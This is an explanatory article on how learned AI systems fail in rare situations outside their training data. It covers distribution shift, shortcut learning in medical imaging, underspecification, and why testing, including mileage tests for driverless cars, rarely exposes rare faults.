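# Machine stupidity as a tail risk: how AI systems fail in rare situations, and why people trust them too much

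## What does it mean to call machine stupidity a tail risk?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan uses the phrase "machine stupidity" for the failing of machines that make decisions they lack the intelligence to make. Such a machine may decide well many times and then fail badly on a rare event that was missing from its training data, the past examples its developers used to build it. In Mullainathan's words, machine stupidity "creates a tail risk". A tail risk is the risk of a severe loss from an unlikely event. The term refers to the tail of a probability distribution, the thin outer end where the unlikely outcomes are.

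The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the statement near the end of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, on page 279 according to Aaron, who reviewed it online. The Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019) described the book as exposing the technology's realistic limits. The statement is probably five years older than the book. In November 2014 Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer one another's essays, published the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014), and the page lists Mullainathan among the people who joined the discussion.

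The extracts in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* show that Mitchell's worry is similar to Mullainathan's. AI systems err when their input differs too much from their training examples, and people can rarely predict when that will happen. People also attribute human qualities to these systems, and so trust them more than they should. In the short term, Mitchell fears the combination of these problems, in which people give too much autonomy to systems whose limits nobody fully knows. (Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, which The Yale Review published in June 2026, discusses the "dangerous unknowns" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Mullainathan also made the further, disputed claim that stupidity is more frightening than machine intelligence.

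### Learning from examples

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a learned system gets its rules from examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its engineers gather old applications, each with a note of whether the borrower repaid, and feed them to a network of simple calculating units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights. The network outputs a prediction for each application. When a prediction is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the error, then repeats the process with more applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this procedure, called deep learning, as the foundation of today's general-purpose AI.

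Nobody writes down the rule a network learns in training, and it may not be the rule the engineers wanted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells a story from Mitchell's book about a graduate student who had, it seemed, trained a network to pick out photographs with an animal in them. The student found that the network was actually picking out photographs with blurry backgrounds. Nature photographers usually focus on the animal and let the scenery blur, so animals and blurry backgrounds appeared together in the training photographs. The network would presumably have missed a deer in front of a sharp hillside, and nobody could have known this from its earlier success.

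### The vocabulary of rare failures

A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations its training data came from, and how often each one occurs. If a car company records driving data only on sunny days, its training distribution consists of sunny days, whatever weather its customers later drive in. Frequency matters as well as range, because a system trained on one wet afternoon and a thousand dry ones won't learn much about rain, even though rain is within the range.

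*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training distribution. A University of Washington lecture illustrates it with a model that interprets X-rays. The developers take images from a few hospitals and set some aside at random as a test. A good score on that test is evidence about the same hospitals. It is much weaker evidence about a new one, where the scanners and the patients may differ. In symbols, with x for the input and y for the correct answer, a shift means that

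$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Since the formula covers x and y jointly, the inputs can look the same as before while the right answers change. The same loan application may come from a safe borrower in a boom but a risky one in a recession. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points this out but also cautions that a shift does not by itself establish that a system will fail, because much depends on which features changed. If the change is confined to rare situations with serious consequences, overall performance can stay steady while the danger grows.

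The most useful definition of *edge case* comes from Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines it as anything the training data under-represent or leave out, whether or not people find it unusual. Koopman's team once found that an early system for detecting objects on the road had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A yellow raincoat was an edge case for that system, even though it is an ordinary sight to drivers. Ordinary things can also form an edge case when the training data don't include them in that combination. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole involve much the same objects but call for different driving.

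Koopman also says that any mistake by a driverless car, short of an equipment defect, is an edge case by definition, and concedes that some readers will object. Their objection has some merit, because if every mistake is an edge case, calling a particular crash one doesn't explain it. The definition is more useful when someone can check the training data for what was missing.

A *heavy tail* is a pattern in which many kinds of event are each rare but together too common to ignore. A driver might, for example, come across a mattress, a ladder or a loose horse in the road. If ten thousand such oddities each turn up once in ten million trips, then about one trip in a thousand meets one. Statisticians often use the same term for the sizes of losses, where a few enormous ones dominate the total, but here it refers to the variety of events. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum discussion, observes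 that rare problems also tend to differ in kind from one another, so fixing one doesn't fix the others.

Collecting more data helps less than one might hope, because even a large dataset can miss the rare outcomes that matter most. Koopman illustrates this with the Powerball lottery. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so someone trying to learn the payoffs from a record of a million tickets would almost certainly find no grand prize in it. Koopman calls severe car crashes an inverse lottery win because they are very rare per mile but are the main concern of safety.

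The same forum discussion illustrates *tail risk* with a hypothetical insurer that would lose 10 billion dollars if every building it covered burned down, an event expected once in a million months, or about 83,000 years. The expected loss averages 10,000 dollars a month, but none of it is likely to appear in any monthly accounts that people will see.

*Brittleness* is abrupt failure after a small or unfamiliar change in the situation. In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), a short essay for Edge, Mullainathan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg return to lending for their example. An algorithm that learns from millions of small consumer loans will beat people at spotting the good ones. Given a few thousand loans to complex businesses instead, it "quickly starts to flail" because it no longer has the long, repetitive record it depended on. Even the effect of a seemingly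 modest change is hard to judge beforehand. They write that an executive who asks whether the British system will work in Brazil gets no satisfying answer. They call the region in which an algorithm works well its "comfort zone". This region is hard to describe, and an algorithm can easily end up outside it.

*Overtrust* is relying on a system more than its performance warrants. A driver overtrusts a navigation app if, after a hundred faultless trips, they follow it down a flooded lane. Mullainathan later helped to measure one way this happens. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements. Each participant guessed how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the guess. Vafa et al. used these data to build a predictor of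 how people generalise from one answer to the next, and compared its output with the real answers of eight models.

When correct and incorrect answers counted equally, GPT-4, then the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best. When the researchers weighted errors as a cautious user would, one who relies on a model only at 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last. It scored 0.379 on a scale from zero to one, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The gap is small, the models are now old, and the researchers used a statistical model in place of people for this final step. Even so, people who saw a strong model succeed were too hopeful about its other abilities, and this lowered its score when errors counted heavily.

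### Expected loss

A single product holds these ideas together:

$$\text{expected loss} = N \times q \times (1 - c) \times S$$

The expected loss from a system's blunders over some period is N × q × (1 − c) × S. N is the number of times people use the system in that period, and q is the chance of a blunder on each use, where a blunder is an error serious enough to do harm if nobody catches it. The chance that someone catches the blunder in time is c, and S is the loss if nobody does. N × q is therefore the expected number of blunders, and multiplying by (1 − c) gives the expected number that nobody catches in time. If there are different kinds of blunder, the expected loss is the sum of this product over all kinds. Under a heavy tail, that sum has a great many terms, each with a tiny q.

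A blunder here means an unintended error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates such mistakes from misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm, and from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

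In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals uses an AI system to read a million scans a year, so N is 1,000,000. The system blunders on one scan in 10,000, or 100 a year. Radiologists catch 95% of these blunders and miss five. If each missed blunder costs $200,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, or $1 a scan.

Now suppose that one scan in a hundred comes from a new clinic whose scanner was absent from the training data, and that the system blunders on one in a hundred of those scans. It then makes 99 blunders on the 990,000 familiar scans and another 100 on the 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The expected loss almost doubles, but the share of scans without a blunder falls only from 99.99% to 99.98%, a change few people would notice in a yearly average.

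A fall in the catch rate can do as much damage as a rise in the blunder rate. Suppose the hospitals in the original scan example buy a better system that blunders half as often, 50 times a year. The radiologists find so little to correct that they check less carefully, and c falls from 95% to 80%. The expected loss then doubles to two million dollars, because ten blunders get through instead of five.

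As that case suggests, the letters are not independent. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which trust affects q directly. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle advanced calculus may well give it all three kinds of problem, and if the three come in equal numbers, a third of its answers will be wrong. The same user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, where it makes no errors. So q depends on both the system and the work people choose to give it.

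An expected loss is also only an average, so it can hide the rare, very large loss that makes a tail risk dangerous. Five separate losses of 200,000 dollars every year and a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing 100 million dollars both average a million dollars a year. A hospital group can budget for the first, but the second will most likely cause no losses for decades and then bankrupt someone. Such a large loss becomes more plausible when every hospital runs the same software, because one unfamiliar situation can then cause all the missed scans together. Koopman warns that "Getting lucky doesn't scale," and a clean record may reflect luck, a small N, or a low q.

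Engineers' disputes about rare failures are mostly about q. They disagree about why learned systems go wrong in situations missing from their training data, why tests so seldom reveal these failures, and whether more capable models blunder less. Driverless cars have been a public test of the same questions. c depends partly on whether a system can recognize cases it can't handle and hand them over, and partly on whether the people working with it are still checking. S depends largely on circumstances, such as how quickly anyone can step in and how many others rely on the same machine. None of the three is enough by itself to decide whether to use the system, because the people who would otherwise do the work have their own q, c and S.

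## Why do learned systems fail on situations missing from their training data?

Developers build most learned systems by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. They first pick a loss, a number for how bad each wrong answer is. A training algorithm then searches a large family of models for one whose average loss is as small as possible. For n training examples with inputs x and right answers y, and with ℓ for the loss, it looks for the model f that minimises

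$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers want a model to have a low loss on future cases. Its average loss on the training cases is close to its average loss on future ones because a large random sample resembles the population it came from, which is also why opinion polls work. The family of models must also not be so flexible that it can memorise the sample, so developers check the result on examples they held back. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) states that this guarantee requires the training and test cases to come from one fixed distribution. If future cases come from a different distribution, a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on them, just as a good poll of Norwegians doesn't predict how Peruvians will vote.

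Rare situations count for little even inside the training distribution. If we sort its cases into kinds of situation, the expected loss is a weighted sum,

$$R(f) = \sum_{s} P_{\text{train}}(s)\; r_s(f)$$

where the weight is the share of situation s in the training distribution and r is the model's average loss in that situation. Suppose one case in 100,000 shows a cyclist carrying a ladder. A model that gets every one of them wrong adds a thousandth of a percentage point to its error rate. If the training distribution contains no such cyclists, the term is zero whatever the model does. Training then neither rewards a right answer about them nor penalises a wrong one, and the model's output is a by-product of what it learned from other cases. Often the by-product is fine, since no two photographs of a cyclist are alike and networks cope with most of them. But nothing in the procedure ensures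 it.

### A worked example with rulers

Suppose a network must sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign, with equal numbers of each. Doctors tend to put a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a ruler appears in 90% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones. A model that labels a photograph malignant if it contains a ruler, and benign otherwise, is right 90% of the time. Suppose a model that classifies by the lesion itself would be right 85% of the time at any clinic.

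Empirical risk minimisation selects the ruler because relying on it gives an error of 10%, compared with 15% for the lesion itself. Combining the two clues doesn't help if their errors are independent, because the ruler is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. At a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, the model calls every lesion malignant and is right half the time, while a model based on the lesion would still have been right 85% of the time. The training had no bug, and a million more photographs from the original hospitals would only have made the choice of the ruler more certain.

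*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a similar simulation. Shape determines the right answer, and colour agrees with that answer in a proportion p of the training cases. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary model's training accuracy rose towards 99%, but its accuracy fell to 14% on test data in which colour disagreed with the right answer in the same proportion of cases. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. Reversing the colours is a deliberate worst case, and few real shifts are as severe. However, the advantage of using colour in training is an example of a general effect. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that learning an irrelevant but correlated feature can lower the loss on ordinary test data, and that this benefit disappears when the correlation does.

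### A limit on how much worse things can get

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a model trained in one place, the source S, should work in another, the target T. Their answer, for yes-or-no classification, is an upper limit on the error in the new place:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) \;+\; \lambda$$

Here h is any rule in the family H that the training algorithm searches, and ε is its error rate in the place that the subscript names. The middle term measures how much the two places differ in ways that rules in H can detect. The divergence d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree at S and how often they disagree at T. Engineers can estimate it without knowing any right answers at T, essentially by training a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new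 ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors at S and T that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares h with that best joint rule. When h errs at T, either the best joint rule also errs or the two rules disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher at T than at S. Whenever they disagree at S, one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

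In the ruler example, let the family contain the ruler rule, the lesion rule and a rule that calls everything malignant. The ruler rule and the "everything" rule disagree on half the original photographs, the ones without a ruler, and on none at the new clinic. No other pair's disagreement rate changes more between the two places, so the middle term is 0.5. The lesion rule has the lowest total error, 0.15 in each place, so λ is 0.3. The ruler rule's error at the new clinic is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. Its actual error there is 0.5. The bound holds, but it is too loose to be useful, because tossing a coin would give an error of 0.5.

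The bound is also useless when λ is large. In that case no rule in the family suits both places, as with the loan applications whose right answers change in a recession. Nobody can measure λ without right answers from the new place, which are often exactly what is missing. And a real estimate of d from m unlabelled cases on each side adds a further term for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{VC}\,\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

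where the VC dimension is a measure of how flexible the family is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a VC dimension of a million and a million cases, this term alone exceeds 20, although an error rate can't exceed 1. For large networks the theorem is more useful as an explanation of what can go wrong than as a safety calculation. Nor does a high limit predict failure, because the actual error may be far below it.

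### Shortcuts

The ruler is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many scattered failures under this name. Its simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location.

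At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to learn shape, but nothing in the pictures favours shape over the other two. Geirhos and colleagues warn that larger datasets don't remove the problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of cow photographs has the same bias, and a network trained on it may still fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows mathematically that simple classifiers can rely on features like the grass even when the proper feature is easy to learn.

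*Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) describes a network that classified lesions accurately but was more likely to call one malignant if the image contained a ruler, a finding Mitchell retells in The Yale Review. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* by Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of similar markings. The researchers took images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas and digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers. They then ran all the versions, with and without bars, through a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a bar, the network correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 43.9% and zero, meaning that in the worst case the network flagged every mole as a melanoma. It still caught the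 real melanomas about as often as before. The lesions were identical in every version, so only the bars can explain the change.

Skin lesion images contain other clues of this kind besides rulers. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists seven artefacts in two widely used collections, including hair, ink, gel bubbles and dark corners. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), a network trained on images with the lesion information removed still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

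A network reading chest X-rays can use a different shortcut, the identity of the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The hospital was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a neural network could identify the source of the NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time.

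The researchers trained a pneumonia detector on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Images in the test | AUC of the jointly trained detector |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.931 |
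| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |

The network's usually quoted scores are 0.931 on a pooled test from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.815 at new hospitals in Indiana. The 0.931 greatly overstated its skill at finding pneumonia, because a patient's hospital helped separate the sick from the healthy. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at any image, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. When the test covered only one of the training hospitals, which removed this clue, the network scored below 0.815. The Indiana score is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five comparisons, performance at the outside hospital was not significantly worse.

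A further experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources. When one source's pneumonia rate was about ten times the other's, the score on pooled test images was higher than with an even split, but the score on images from Indiana did not improve.

The same fault reappeared in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. It had partly learned the style of the markers that distinguish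 a patient's left from right. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted accordingly, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Data can shift even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from its own institution, whose images came from a partly later period. Its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

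Recent work has also found shortcuts outside medicine. One standard language task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports results for a small model trained on the second sentence alone. It scored 61.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing and 89.4% for the same kind of model trained on both sentences. The wording of the second sentence therefore often gives away the answer, but this result doesn't show how heavily the model trained on both sentences relies on that shortcut.

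Training models not to rely on shortcuts can make them less accurate in ordinary cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers gave two models that handle both images and text extra training on examples of misleading correlations. The more kinds of correlation the training included, the better both models did on kinds they hadn't seen. But their accuracy fell on ordinary images, where the usual associations hold and shortcuts help.

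### Equal scores, different models

In the ruler example, the model learns the shortcut because using it scores better than using the lesion, so anyone who trains on those photographs should end up with the same defect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious failure, in which many different models may score equally well on held-out data and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The paper calls such a procedure *underspecified*. The equation x + y = 10 is also underspecified, because nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 1 and 9.

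Suppose the lesion-based model in the ruler example also scored 90% at the original hospitals. Both clues would then work equally well on the training photographs, and which one a network learned might depend on the random numbers that set its initial weights. Two networks trained the same way, with identical scores at the original hospitals, could get 90% and 50% at the new clinic. A buyer who saw only the original scores would have no grounds for choosing between them.

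D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly, changing only details that didn't affect its ordinary score, such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. They then gave the copies stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The copies behaved differently from one another in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records. An ordinary shift in the data would instead lower all their scores together.

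Another routine setting that may matter is the learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Developers often choose it for speed and stability, but according to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), large steps also make a model less dependent on misleading features.

If a sound model is among those that score equally well, developers can prefer it without giving up ordinary accuracy, as D'Amour and colleagues note. The SpuriVerse researchers did measure a loss of accuracy, but the two findings concern different circumstances. Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy if the shortcut improves the ordinary score, but it need not if a sounder rule scores just as well.

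### New categories and new combinations

Sometimes the training data lacks a whole category of cases. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models* compared skin-cancer algorithms with expert dermatologists, using 2,460 expert ratings of 1,269 images. The algorithms did better in most categories, but on images from categories absent from their training data, they were right 6% of the time and the experts 26%. The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies. The experts also did poorly on these images, and the comparison is partly unfair to the algorithms, since dermatologists may have seen those conditions elsewhere.

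More often, everything in the scene is familiar and only the arrangement is new. Koopman's two stop signs are an example. The car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but it should wait at the sign held by a road worker until the worker turns it to the side marked "slow". Koopman adds a school crossing guard's paddle, which means stop when the guard holds it out and nothing when it hangs at the guard's side. A student might also have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

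Collecting more examples can't cover every situation. Thirty yes-or-no details of a scene can combine in more than a billion ways, so ten million training scenes would cover less than 1% of them. To get the rest right, the model must have learned how the details interact. Koopman points out that gaps lie between familiar conditions as well as beyond them. A system trained on dry and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as either one, and such systems tend to be overconfident when this happens.

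*SpurAudio* (2026) directly tested combinations of sound and background, using classifiers that learn a new sound from only one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the sounds came with different backgrounds, and fell further when the background of a test recording matched the examples of another sound. The cow on the beach is also an unfamiliar combination, so the same failure can be described as a shortcut or as an unfamiliar combination.

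Cummings (2021) argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that learned image recognition lacks the expectations people use to fill in what they can't see. A driver, for example, can infer where lane markings run when snow half covers them. Without such expectations, Cummings argues, a system may fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. On this view, adding training examples for each new failure is "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". The argument fits the failures of that period well, but it is weaker as a forecast because it doesn't show that larger or differently trained models can't acquire such expectations.

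### Does ordinary accuracy carry over?

Despite these cases, a model's score on familiar data often predicts its score on unfamiliar data. The largest set of measurements comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and tested each on familiar data and on data from a different distribution. They plotted one score against the other, on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

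A line relating performance on familiar data to performance on new data explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on a freshly collected version of a common set of small photographs. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the same line. The models often did worse on the new data, sometimes by a lot, but the model that did better on familiar data usually did better on new data too. This is consistent with the earlier *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which found that careful empirical risk minimisation did as well across seven datasets as methods designed specially for new distributions.

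Improving ordinary accuracy is often a sensible way to improve performance elsewhere, and the ruler example, in which the better-scoring model does worse at the new clinic, is not typical of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested. But the relation they found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data fails in some important cases. In one test, models must detect whether a patch of tissue from a breast cancer patient contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, so random differences between runs can't fully explain it. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. The relation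 also weakened for some artificial distortions, such as random noise added to photographs, and for one way of dividing up a collection of wildlife pictures.

Even where the line holds, it relates averages over whole datasets. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on misleading features as still common, and notes that a model can have high average accuracy but unacceptable accuracy for particular groups. The satellite test is a partial exception because Miller and colleagues scored each model on its worst region of the world, but a region is still a large category with many images. A model could improve steadily on both averages and still get every cyclist with a ladder wrong.

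## Why are these failures so hard to find by testing?

A test can expose a fault only if it includes a situation that triggers the fault. Engineers find and fix common faults early, so those left in a well-tested system are mostly rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman explained that the benefit of further testing then depends on how many kinds of rare fault there are.

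### The short list and the long list

Two hypothetical driverless cars each do something dangerous once in a million miles, when they meet a situation their developers didn't foresee, which Koopman calls a surprise. One car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. The other is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. A passenger would notice no difference, because the total rate is the same.

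Now suppose the developers drive each car for a billion miles and then repair every fault they saw. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises. The short-list car meets each of its 100 kinds about ten times, so its developers see them all and, with luck, fix them all. The long-list car's surprises are nearly all of different kinds, so its developers have about ten times as many faults to repair. Repairing them removes only 1% of the list, and the car then goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing for the long-list car and 69 million for the short-list car.

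Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every repair works and breaks nothing else. Koopman warns in a later essay that retraining a car on an edge case sometimes fails to fix the fault. The calculation also assumes that all kinds of surprise are equally rare. In reality some are more common than others, so testing would cut the failure rate quickly at first and then more slowly, and developers could not tell from the early progress where the slowdown would begin.

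We would need data to know whether real roads resemble the long list, and Koopman titles his slide on the subject as a question. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says only that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing each failure as it appears.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Developers can't look up the length of the list, but they can learn something about it from how often surprises repeat. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how during their wartime codebreaking. If a log holds N observations, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

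$$P(\text{next observation is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a test fleet logs 200 surprises. Thirty-one kinds came up more than once and account for 140 of them, while the other 60 kinds came up once each. The next surprise then has about a 60/200, or 30%, chance of being a new kind. If surprises come once every million miles, perfectly repairing all 91 known kinds would still leave one about every 3.3 million miles.

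This works because a record picked at random from the log can stand in for the next surprise the developers will meet, and the other 199 for the surprises they have already seen. There is a 30% chance that the record is one of the 60 whose kind appeared only once, in which case the other 199 include none of the same kind.

The estimate would be very different for Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, almost every kind of surprise in the short-list car's log would have appeared more than once, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the long-list car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. A developer who keeps such a log can therefore tell the two cars apart long before finding most of the faults.

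The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of surprise, which is hard to decide. An engineer might count a ladder in the road and a ladder falling off a van as one kind or two, and finer sorting produces more kinds that appear only once. The most sensible test is probably whether one repair would fix both. The estimate also depends on someone noticing and recording each surprise, and it doesn't show what the unseen kinds are or how much harm they would do.

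### What a clean record proves

Often a system passes its tests with no serious failure at all. Let q be the chance of failure on each trial, as in the formula for expected loss, and suppose that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − q)ⁿ. A large q would make such a run unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any q for which the chance is below 5%, so the highest value that survives satisfies

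$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, which gives

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (the rule of three).

To support the blunder rate of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier hospital example, the developers would need 30,000 scans without a blunder. Even if they had included the new clinic at its 1% share, only 300 of those scans would come from there. If the AI made no blunders on those 300, the rule of three would put the clinic's blunder rate below 1%, a limit a hundred times higher than the one for the hospitals as a whole.

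*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testers would need far more miles to measure the death rate closely, or to show that the cars are safer than people.

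| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', from a test without a single failure | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

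Testers can therefore measure ordinary crashes within a practical distance, but not deaths. A self-driving car with half as many crashes as human drivers would also have half as many deaths if the same share of its crashes were fatal. But a car that fails badly in rare situations might crash less often than people do and still have unusually severe crashes.

A good car can easily fail the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe still has only about a 22% chance. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman points out that a death the day after such a run would undo the conclusion. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Koopman guesses that nobody will really know how safe the cars are until they have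 driven about a billion.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet as large as 100 cars. Ten thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in 46 days and 11 billion in about five years. But a fleet of that size would probably be carrying paying passengers already, so most of the evidence would arrive after the decision to release the cars.

### Aircraft software and the limits of backup

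*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the kind of programs that control aircraft. Software doesn't wear out like an engine. Its faults are there from the start, and its failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive irregularly. The same is true of a trained network whose weights no longer change.

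Butler and Finelli used a standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy of the program would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. They found an exception in programs that make decisions rarely but run quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a single copy falls to 16 days. However, someone still has to check whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than running the program and, for a system that reads scans, may require a biopsy.

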